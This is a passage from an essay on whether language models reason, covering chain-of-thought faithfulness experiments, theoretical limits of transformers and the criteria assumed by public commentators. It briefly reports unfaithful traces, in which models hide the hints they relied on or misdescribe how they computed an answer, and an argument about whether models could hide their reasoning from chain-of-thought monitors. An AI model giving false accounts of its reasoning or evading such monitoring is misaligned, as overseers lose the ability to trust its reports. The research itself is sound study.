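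The outcome would probably be a matter of degree. When the bridge is replaced, a model that combines several routes may switch to the predicted answer on some questions and keep its original answer on others, or it may shift only part of its probability to the predicted answer. The mechanistic criterion would then need a further rule for how much of the answer must depend on the bridge, and nobody has proposed an obvious threshold.

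## Whether written chains of thought are evidence of reasoning

If a model writes "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" before it answers, a reader can see the bridge entity, Texas, without searching the model's activations. A chain of thought like this looks like a record of an algorithm being run. To be one, it has to be valid (each step follows from the question and the earlier steps), causal (the answer depends on the steps) and meaningful (the words stand for the same things in the model's computation as they do for a reader).

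Suppose a model adds 347 and 285 in writing, starting with "7 + 5 = 12, carry 1". We can check validity by reading the steps, but a model that can get the answer without them could still write valid steps that have no effect on the answer. To check the other two conditions, we can change "carry 1" to "carry 0" and let the model continue. If the answer changes at all, the step is causal. If it changes to 622, the model probably uses "carry 0" as we do.

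### Traces from the wrong maze

Most chains of thought are in loose English, which makes their validity hard to check. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They used a standard search algorithm called A*, which next explores the square with the lowest sum of distance traveled and estimated distance left. The algorithm's written record, or trace, lists both distances for each square it considers, so a program can check every line.

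They trained three models from scratch on the same 500,000 mazes with correct paths. One model saw no traces, one saw the correct trace for each maze, and one saw traces that belonged to other mazes. These are the results on 1,000 new mazes of the same kind:

| Traces in training | Mazes solved | Solved mazes with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | No traces |
| From the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
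| From a different maze | 83.3% | 0% |

For more open, cave-like mazes, training on irrelevant traces gave much higher accuracy than training on correct ones, 89% against 56%. Fine-tuning an existing model with 8 billion weights gave broadly similar results. A trace can therefore improve a model's accuracy without being valid, and we could not learn anything about how the third model found its paths by reading its traces.

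The second model's traces are more impressive because when it solved a maze, it had nearly always written a complete, error-free search that led to the path it gave. *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) similarly reported that on more than 90% of test mazes, its models wrote traces thousands of tokens long without a wrong token.

However, traces were valid less often on harder problems. In another experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues tested a model on mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training. It solved 16% of the hardest mazes, and only 52% of those solutions came with a valid trace. Further training that rewarded correct paths didn't reliably make traces more valid. For the model trained on correct traces, it raised the share of cave-like mazes solved from 56% to 89%, but the share of valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. Developers train reasoning models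 in a similar way, usually rewarding the answer and ignoring the steps.

The comparison doesn't show whether the second model used its valid traces. The third model's success shows that valid traces aren't necessary for high accuracy, but two models can solve the same mazes in different ways. To find out whether the second model used its traces, researchers would have to edit one of its valid traces and see whether the model's path changed to match.

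### Dots in place of words

Irrelevant text might help in the same way as filler tokens, by letting the network do more computation. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, had already shown that this can happen without words. They gave a tiny transformer a list of numbers and asked whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0.

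With lists of 12 three-digit numbers, the model was right 66% of the time when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing, and 100% of the time when a row of filler dots came before the answer. On a related task, it scored 79% when it answered immediately, 94% with filler and 95% with written steps.

Dots suit this problem because its parts are independent. The network can simultaneously add a different pair of numbers at each dot, then look in the next layer for a third number that completes each sum. The model learned to do this only when its training also included written solutions that broke the problem into independent sums. When each step in the written solutions depended on earlier ones, the model almost always failed to use the dots.

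Some recent large models answer multi-step questions better when given filler, even without special training. Brauer and colleagues also found that particular dots can hold particular numbers. They asked DeepSeek V3 for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, with 50 dots before the answer. The first number was readable mainly at 12 positions. When they copied in the activations at those positions from a question with a different first number, the answer to that other question rose 65 places in the model's ranking of possible answers. Copying the activations at the other 41 positions raised it only 12 places.

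The dots contain no reasoning for a reader to check or interpret, but the network's computation at their positions affects the answer. The absence of written reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a model did not reason.

Brauer and colleagues also compared filler dots with written steps on linked equations. With dots, the intermediate values were spread across the dots and appeared through the layers in much the same order as when the model answered immediately. With written steps, each value became readable in the activations just before the model wrote it. This is some evidence that the written numbers were meaningful, but it comes from one model and one task. The researchers didn't treat it as proof that the two methods differ.

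### Steps with little effect

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much individual steps affect the answers of reasoning models. They changed the numbers in a step slightly, made the model answer immediately afterwards, and recorded how far its confidence in its original final answer moved. They then repeated the test with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed as well, because a step can look useless when the earlier ones already give the answer away. A step's score is the average size of the two effects:

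score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

For example, suppose changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are not. The effects are 0.02 and 0.30, so the score is their average, 0.16. On the first test alone, the step would have looked almost irrelevant.

On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. When they deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps and had the model answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy. But its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps, so some of the text clearly affected its answers.

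These figures probably overstate how much of the text is decorative. Because the model has to answer right after the step, the test misses any effect the step would have had on what the model wrote next. Deleting steps afterwards doesn't solve this, because the later steps already contain their results. Once a model has written the tens digit of 632, we can delete "carry 1" without changing the total, but the model may have needed it to get that digit right. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is approximate and may miss some causal routes.

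Their results on self-checking are harder to dismiss. In some cases, a model wrote a correct check but still gave a wrong answer when the researchers put errors into the earlier steps. By adding a certain pattern to the activations for the check, they got the model to use it and recover the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases. So we can't tell from the words "let me check" whether the check influences the answer.

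The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites work consistent with this, which found that reasoning models rarely change an answer when they reconsider it. It also cites a 2025 study by Bogdan and colleagues, which found that the sentences that most influenced the answer were those that set out plans or dealt with uncertainty.

### Problems that require written steps

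The running-total experiment showed that some problems are too long for a model to solve without writing. There is also a mathematical reason to expect this, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. If it answers immediately, it can solve only problems that split into parts it can work on at the same time. These problems belong to the class TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth and reasonable size can solve, however long the input.

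Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how written tokens extend this. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), they did the same for blank tokens, which are like Pfau's dots. For a question of length *n*, the results are:

| Tokens before the answer | What an idealized transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
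| Blank tokens, up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* written tokens | At most slightly more than with none |
| About *n* written tokens | Also anything a finite-state machine can do |
| Written tokens, up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time |

Written tokens add more than blank ones, such as dots, because the model can use each result in the next step. This matters, for example, when tracking a long series of swaps among five cups. Under standard but unproved conjectures, this problem lies outside TC⁰, so no number of dots would be enough to solve it for every length.

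Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved without such conjectures that transformers can solve more problems with longer chains of thought. For example, some problems can be solved with about *n*¹·⁰¹ written steps but not with about *n*. The proof starts from a classic theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Transformers that write out steps and ordinary computers can simulate each other fairly efficiently, so *t*⁹ steps can solve problems that *t* steps cannot. The proof then narrows this gap by showing that if one small increase in steps added nothing, the next would add nothing either. Repeating this argument up to *t*⁹ would contradict the first result.

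These theorems are about inputs of unlimited length and the best possible weights, not the weights training finds. A large enough network may solve any particular short problem without writing, so the theorems don't conflict with the maze results. But if a model reliably solves longer and longer problems like cup-swapping, its text must carry information from one step to the next rather than serve merely as filler, though possibly in a code that readers would misunderstand.

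### The argument against "thinking"

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) say researchers should stop describing chains of thought as reasoning or thinking. They accept that this text improves accuracy and sometimes makes sense to readers. But they argue that it doesn't have to make sense, and that when it does, this may be because the training data contained similar explanations. They therefore recommend checking the solution instead of trusting it because the steps look sensible.

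Part of their case is about harm. In one of their studies, people who saw a model's trace, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw only the answer. In another, smaller models learned most from the long traces of DeepSeek-R1, which people rated hardest to interpret.

As an alternative, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest treating the text as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write. If *T* is the task and *A* is the added text, then *A* is useful when:

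P(solution | *T* + *A*) > P(solution | *T*)

This formula doesn't require *A* to be readable. But the formula holds for any useful text, including correct column addition, so it can't show whether the text helps by recording intermediate results or in some other way. They describe the idea as speculative.

They also criticize DeepSeek for interpreting an "aha" in R1's text as a moment of insight. They argue that the model has no internal state that could suddenly change, and that its next pass differs only in having one more token as input. But the activations that led to the "aha" could still reflect the discovery of a mistake. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which probes found information about whether an answer was correct that was closely related to whether the model reconsidered. Others have found patterns of activation that control such behavior. An "aha" may therefore reflect the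 discovery of a mistake in some cases but not in others.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view, telling Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". The results he cites are impressive, but they don't show that the chain of thought is meaningful. William Merrill, who worked on both the dots experiment and the theorems, told the magazine that nothing guarantees it is.

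A better reply applies only to problems that a model can't solve without writing. Brauer and colleagues cite Scott Emmons and others, who argue that on such problems it is hard for a model to hide what it is doing from someone monitoring the text, unless it gets a lot of help. This is plausible because the model has to use the text to store its intermediate results. But Kambhampati and colleagues point out that even supporters of monitoring call the connection between the text and the answer fragile.

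Nobody should assume that a trace is meaningful, but the conclusion that only circumstantial evidence links traces to internal computation now seems too strong. Zhao and colleagues changed steps in the trace and saw answers change, and Brauer and colleagues found values written in the trace in the model's activations at the expected moments. Both findings are limited to certain tasks, so they support testing traces case by case.

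### What an unfaithful trace leaves open

Researchers call a chain of thought unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Brauer and colleagues cite one experiment in which researchers put hints in the prompt. In some settings, reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

An unfaithful trace is useless as evidence of how the model reached its answer, but it doesn't show that the model failed to reason. Claude's account of how it had added 36 and 59 was false, but the model had internal states for the last digit and the approximate total. An unfaithful trace could equally well accompany a guess. To tell whether the model reasoned or guessed, we have to look at its activations or test it on other problems.

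People also give explanations that don't match how they reached a conclusion, as Kambhampati and colleagues note, and we don't infer that they never reason. The comparison is limited because we have other grounds for thinking that people reason. But it shows that accurately describing one's reasoning is a separate ability from reasoning.

### The model and its text as one system

The written text can be part of the procedure as well as evidence about what happens inside the network. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), proofs about written steps usually have the text store the state and memory of a simple computer while the network carries out one step at a time. The network and the text together run the whole algorithm, which the network doesn't do in any single pass.

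Pan and colleagues describe something similar in trained models, where some attention heads attend to earlier written steps and carry the results forward. In a counting task, for example, one such head attends to "Step 4" when the model writes "Step 5".

A model that adds by columns in writing can therefore satisfy the algorithmic criterion as part of a larger system, even if the network alone doesn't. The steps have to be valid and causal, but they don't have to be readable. If a model always wrote "red" for a carried 1 and then added 1 to the next column, it would still be doing column addition, although a reader might see nonsense and would have to work out the code before checking the steps.

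The maze model trained on correct traces may have been running A* on familiar mazes together with its text, if its paths depended on what it wrote. The model trained on irrelevant traces was not doing this, because the searches it wrote had nothing to do with the maze it was solving. The procedure that found its paths must have been outside the text, presumably in its activations.

When someone adds on paper, we say that the person did the reasoning. The paper only stores results, and the person applies every rule. The text and the network divide the work in the same way. The 20-disk Tower of Hanoi was an exception, because a separate program kept track of the position and chose each move by a vote. With an ordinary chain of thought, the only outside help is the loop that adds each new token to the input. A model needs that loop to write any sentence longer than one token, so it would be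 odd to count the sentence as the model's work but not the calculation.

To find out whether a particular model works this way, researchers need to edit its original chain of thought and see how the answer changes. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the original chains of thought of their reasoning models. Outsiders can therefore run this test properly only on models whose developers release the full text.

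## The criteria each side of the public dispute assumes

People who argue in public about whether language models reason rarely say what they mean by "reason". We can often infer their meaning from the evidence they offer or dismiss.

### How to find out what somebody means

One way to tell which criterion a speaker assumes is to ask what finding would change their mind. Suppose a model answers every question correctly, and we then learn that it looked the answers up in a stored list. A speaker who still says the model reasons is using the behavioral criterion, while one who withdraws the claim is using an algorithmic or mechanistic one. If no finding would change the speaker's mind, they have probably decided how to use the word "reason".

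The other way is to stop using the word. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from disagreement about what an expression means. His best-known example comes from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that it always faces him from the far side, and the dispute is over whether the man goes around the squirrel. Once everyone has noticed that he passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel but never gets behind it, there is nothing more to learn about either of them.

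Chalmers tests whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word and looking for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about. The new disagreement has to be part of the old one, which roughly means that if the parties came to agree on whether the new sentence is true, they would also agree on the original question. If nobody can find such a sentence, the dispute was probably verbal. Chalmers allows an exception for words so basic that the issue can't be stated without them, as might be true of "good", but he thinks such cases are rare.

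Two people might disagree about whether the table program, which adds by lookup, reasons. If they can't use the word "reasons", they agree that the program gets all million sums right and that it calculates nothing, so they have nothing left to argue about. If they were discussing a language model instead, they might still have a real disagreement about whether it could add two 60-digit numbers.

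The same dispute can be verbal for one pair of people and factual for another, and this may be true of the dispute over whether models reason. Chalmers also points out that some verbal disputes matter, because laws and attitudes depend on what counts as murder or torture, for example. To a small degree, they also depend on what counts as reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) links whether models reason like humans to how far we can trust them and how closely we should supervise them. But someone who wants to know how far to trust a model would do better to ask that directly.

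### Sébastien Bubeck

When Quanta Magazine asked Bubeck whether OpenAI's model used the proof checker Lean, he said the model "is reasoning like a human would" and added that people don't use Lean when they reason. His remark sounds like a claim about procedure, and so like the algorithmic criterion, but in context he may have meant only that the model worked without a checker, which few skeptics would have reason to deny.

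In the same article, he says it is "more interesting and more productive to talk about what they can do" than about why they can do it. These statements are consistent, since he could believe that models reason like people and still find the subject unproductive. But he mostly supports his claim with results, and a correct proof can't show that the process behind it was humanlike. If he answers doubts about the process by pointing to results, he has moved from the algorithmic criterion to the behavioral one.

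The stronger claim would be in trouble if the model reached the same proof however OpenAI edited its earlier steps.

Bubeck dismissed Apple's puzzle results as a problem of older models, but he didn't call the puzzles irrelevant. This suggests he would count it against current models if they failed in the same way.

### Kambhampati, Mitchell and Linzen

Subbarao Kambhampati has consistently held that models "probably are not learning the algorithm" most of the time, a view that fits the algorithmic criterion better than any other. In a June 2025 message to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, he wrote that this failing is "not a complete deal killer on their use". He described models as learning to approximate the unfolding of an algorithm over longer and longer stretches. More successes therefore won't change his mind unless an approximation could not have produced them.

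Evidence from inside a model might refute Kambhampati's claim about what language models do "most of the time". Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that researchers trained to trace variables through short programs, such as finding the value of *a* when *a* = *b*, *b* = *c* and *c* = 7. The network began with shallow heuristics and ended with a general mechanism that worked for any variables and values. This shows that a transformer can learn an algorithm, which Kambhampati doesn't deny. To refute his claim, researchers would have to find such mechanisms in ordinary language models across many tasks. Both sides could cite other evidence that Millière and Buckner discuss, which suggests that language models have a general circuit for syllogisms but that learned information about the world can override it.

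Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wants "the right answer for the right reason, so you can trust these things". This rules out judging by answers alone, but the "right reason" could be either a procedure or an internal state that causes the answer. In a study of colored-grid puzzles, her group counted a rule as unintended if it differed from the one the puzzle's designer had in mind, so the right reason was roughly the human one. But on a Quanta podcast in August 2026, she described AI as an "alien intelligence" with nonhuman mechanisms. If an alien can be intelligent, as Block's Martians were, its good reasons can differ from human ones. Either she has loosened her standard, or she cares less about humanlike concepts than about reasons that keep working on new problems.

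The podcast also discusses Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was picking up unconscious cues from his questioners. Mitchell doesn't always require a system to reach its answers for good reasons, though. She says that how much the process matters depends on the case, and mentions AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, which works although nobody knows what statistical associations it uses.

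Tal Linzen wants AI to apply algorithms reliably "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not". He states this goal without relying on the disputed word, as Chalmers recommends, so the remark is not evidence that he holds any particular criterion for reasoning.

Højer also avoids the word "reasoning", preferring "inference". Bubeck could accept Højer's point that models aren't guaranteed to be logically consistent and still say that models reason as people do, so their dispute on this point seems almost entirely about wording.

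### Gary Marcus from 2025 to 2026

Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks handle problems like those in their training data but break down on others. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?* (June 2025), he welcomed Apple's study as support for this view and called it "truly embarrassing" that models could not reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that AI solved in 1957 and that a bright, patient seven-year-old can learn.

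He also conceded that many people fail with eight disks, but answered that we invented computers to do large, tedious jobs reliably, and that artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with a computer's dependability. This changes the standard from reasoning to reliability. If people who fail with eight disks can still reason, a model that fails may be able to reason too. Its failure still shows that we shouldn't trust it with long, exact jobs, which is much closer to Linzen's concern.

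Marcus's article also quotes a message from Iman Mirzadeh, a lead author of Apple's study, who says that, judging from the models' "thoughts", "their process is not logical and intelligent". This assumes the algorithmic criterion and treats the chain of thought as a record of the procedure the model followed. Marcus presents the study as strengthening Kambhampati's critique as well as his own, but Kambhampati denies that chains of thought are such a record. If he is right, they are poor evidence of whether the process is logical. Mirzadeh's other evidence, that models failed even with the algorithm in the prompt, doesn't have this problem.

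A month later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called this "awfully impressive". But they saw little reason to assume that the undisclosed techniques would work on other kinds of problem, and they wanted to know how the companies had built and trained the systems. They also noted that OpenAI's system used more than 300 lines of algebra to solve a geometry problem correctly, where a contestant would have written a proof in Euclid's style, and suggested that this might reflect a limit in the system's understanding.

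Marcus drew a broad conclusion from a failure without knowing how the models worked, but wanted to know how they worked before drawing one from a success. This asymmetry is partly fair, because one failure can refute the claim that a model is reliable everywhere, while one success can't establish it. But failure on one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, can't establish his conclusion that models like Claude and o3 had only a remote chance of reaching general intelligence.

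Some of Marcus's statements from autumn 2026 are more careful. When OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results in October, he complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) that the company had not disclosed its procedure or failure rate. He wrote that the system might be a real step toward general intelligence or might have "no generality whatsoever".

In November, Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, a special-purpose use of brute force that led to little else. He stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that it relied on Lean and on mathlib,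 a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that has no equivalent in business or biology.

Marcus consistently asks whether an ability extends to other kinds of problem, which is the behavioral criterion applied to a very wide range of inputs. But he has changed how much weight he gives to results on formal problems. In June 2025, he counted failure on the Tower of Hanoi, a formal puzzle where a program can check every move, heavily against the models. By November 2026, he gave little weight to success in a formal field because he considers such fields special. The distinction was not new, since he says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help more with mathematics than with other fields. Still, if formal problems are a poor guide to general ability, then failure on the Tower of Hanoi was also weak evidence against the models' general ability.

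His comparison with brute force rests partly on the proof's length, which he gave as 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge has since admitted this figure was a joke, and gives the true length as 60,000 pages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Much of the length was therefore unnecessary, but this doesn't tell us how Claude found the proof. Lean also can't explain all of the models' success in mathematics. The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols* reports that the 2025 Olympiad systems worked in ordinary language without symbolic tools, though such tools may have helped in training.

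### Defenders who argue from results

Many people who say that language models reason never define reasoning. For example, OpenAI credits the unit distance proof to a "general-purpose reasoning model", where "reasoning" is the name of a type of product.

In *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects that commentators called models' failures in Apple's study "an inability to reason" when the researchers had asked for every move instead of an algorithm. He evidently doesn't think reasoning requires flawless execution, but his objection doesn't show what he thinks it does require. The programmer Simon Willison likens the puzzles to trick questions, made so long that models run out of space to answer, though most of the failures came well before that point. He criticizes the test without saying that models reason.

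The computer scientist Scott Aaronson meant the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ironically, and had to add a note explaining this to readers who thought he was insulting the models. "Stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, and many people now use it to mean that models only recombine what they have read. But Millière and Buckner point out that the paper was mainly about linguistic meaning. Someone could consistently hold that a model's words mean nothing to it and that it can prove the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson's joke is a better criticism of people who thought models would never produce important new mathematics.

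*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, as predicting that the methods behind the same proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. Marcus expects much less. Both think that models improve most where somebody can check the answers, but they disagree about how much of the world allows such checking, and they can state that disagreement without using the word "reasoning".

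The table sets out what these statements support. Where a speaker's words don't imply a criterion, it says so.

| Speaker | Claim | Criterion assumed | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck | The model reasons as a human would | Algorithmic, if he means it literally | The model reaches the same proof whatever its earlier steps say |
| Bubeck | What models can do is the more productive subject | Behavioral, if this is about reasoning at all | Knowing how models work turns out to predict their failures better than past results do |
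| Kambhampati | Models mostly don't learn the algorithm | Algorithmic | General mechanisms turn up in ordinary language models across many tasks |
| Mirzadeh | The models' process is not logical | Algorithmic | The chains of thought turn out not to reflect the process |
| Mitchell | We need right answers for the right reasons | Algorithmic or mechanistic | Models that use shortcuts prove just as dependable on new problems |
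| Linzen | AI should apply algorithms reliably | None | Little, since this is a goal |
| Højer | Models perform inference, not reasoning | Algorithmic, with guaranteed consistency | A training method that guarantees consistency |
| Marcus, June 2025 | Models don't reason reliably beyond their training data | Behavioral, with a computer's reliability | Models solve long, unfamiliar puzzles without tools |
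| Marcus, November 2026 | The success in mathematics may not carry over | Behavioral, over a wider range | The same methods bring similar advances in biology or business |
| Mowshowitz | Failing to list every move is not an inability to reason | None stated | The models that fail also can't state the method or use it on small cases |
| Aaronson | The supposed parrots proved the Riemann hypothesis | None stated; he argues from results | The models turn out to have contributed little to the proof |
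| Yudkowsky | The methods should extend to anything testable | None | Little progress in testable fields outside mathematics |

### A theorem against a puzzle

A defender might say that models reason because one disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. A skeptic might reply that they don't, because models given the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi couldn't solve the puzzle with eight disks. Both results are real, but they come from different models in different years. A single model could also disprove the conjecture and fail at the puzzle, and so could an excellent mathematician.

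Without the word "reason", the defender's claim is that a model found a valid proof that nobody knew, and the skeptic's is that some models failed to carry out a procedure they had been given. Each can accept the other's claim, so if they meant nothing more, they disagreed only about the meaning of the word. The defender was using a behavioral criterion and looking at the best performance, while the skeptic was using an algorithmic criterion and looking at dependability.

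They probably did have something else in mind, namely what models will do next. Here are three predictions that a defender and a skeptic might disagree about:

- Given the rules of a newly invented puzzle and a method for solving it, the model that disproved the conjecture could carry out 5,000 steps without outside tools.
- When it fails at mathematics, the problem will usually be one with few similar examples in its training data.
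- It will make about as few serious mistakes in fields where nobody can check its answers automatically.

None of these sentences contains the word "reason", and experiments could test all of them, though the last would need a lot of expert labor.

Chalmers's test also requires that agreement on these predictions would bring agreement on the original question. If the model completes the 5,000 steps, Kambhampati would have grounds to concede that it had learned to follow that algorithm, but Marcus might well ask what this has to do with negotiating contracts, an example he quoted after the Riemann proof. If the model fails, Kambhampati would take this as support, but a defender who judges by discoveries could reply that people would fail too. So the dispute between Kambhampati and someone who thinks models have learned general methods is mostly factual. The dispute between Marcus and an admirer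 of the unit distance proof is partly verbal, because some of it would remain after every experiment was over.

The disagreement about failures matters in practice, whether or not we call the process reasoning. If a model produces a correct proof in one attempt out of 50 and Lean rejects the other 49, the user still gets a correct proof. If the same model writes 50 contracts for a company and only one is good, the company has no program to find it. We can't tell from a published theorem whether the model succeeds in one attempt out of 50 or in 49, so Marcus was right to ask OpenAI for its model's failure rate. Anyone who expects success in mathematics to carry over to law also needs that rate.

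### Wishful mnemonics

One diagnosis of the dispute is that AI researchers have fooled themselves with names. The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned of this in his 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". He wrote that a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question", and should instead call it "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics, and Quanta Magazine applies the phrase to "reasoning models", "chains of thought" and "thinking tokens".

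If OpenAI had followed McDermott's advice and called its model G0034, the conjecture would still be false and the proof still valid, but we would not be tempted to assume that the text before the answer is a record of thinking. The warning therefore applies well to chains of thought, where the name suggests a connection that researchers have to establish case by case. It doesn't count against evidence that doesn't depend on the name, such as Claude's switch from Austin to Sacramento when researchers replaced its features for Texas.

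Skeptics also use loaded names, such as "parrot" and "pattern matcher", that suggest a conclusion before anyone has examined a model's internals. Millière and Buckner describe a related mistake, the redescription fallacy, which is to infer from developers' having first trained models to predict tokens that the models do nothing else. Kambhampati told Quanta that "a fake theory is worse than admitting that we don't have a theory", but his own "approximate retrieval" account can't meet that standard without a measure of similarity.

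### Moving the goalposts

Those who say language models reason argue that the existing evidence is sufficient and that skeptics invent a harder test whenever models pass the last one. To judge that charge, we have to compare what a skeptic said before a result with what they said afterward.

In July 2025, Davis and Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy" a prediction by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that world-class AI mathematicians would exist within a year. Ten months later, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Their dismissal was far too confident, though it is debatable whether this result makes the model a world-class mathematician. Skeptics can admit they were wrong about mathematics and still doubt the rest without changing their criteria, but they do change them if they now say that mathematics never mattered. Marcus's article on the Riemann proof falls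 between these two responses, since it mentions his successful forecast from 2024 but omits the one about mathematicians.

The word "proof" is a clearer case. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something that people can share, understand and gain insight from, and argue that the AI proofs don't qualify. The timing of this definition invites suspicion. If we avoid the word, everyone can agree that Lean accepted the argument and that mathematicians don't yet understand it. Aaronson, who was delighted by the result, also thinks that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, and he can say this without denying that the argument is a proof. It is reasonable to want to understand the argument, but the new definition adds no facts to the dispute.

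A new test can be justified if models passed the old one without showing the ability it was meant to measure. For example, researchers who replace puzzles that leaked into the training data are still trying to measure the same ability. The complaint about shifting criteria is fair when critics change what they are trying to measure and claim that they wanted to measure it all along.

Defenders can do something similar by blaming every failure on an obsolete model. The excuse may be true each time, but if they dismiss every failure this way and still count every success, no result could count against the claim that models reason. Bubeck partly avoids this because he named GPT-5.5 as the point from which the problem disappears, and anyone with access to a later model can check. Yudkowsky makes a related argument for the Riemann hypothesis as a milestone, that people had named it in advance,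 but they had named it as a warning sign of dangerous AI, not as a test of reasoning. To test reasoning, a skeptic and a defender could still agree in advance on an invented puzzle and a number of steps, and each state the failure rate they expect.
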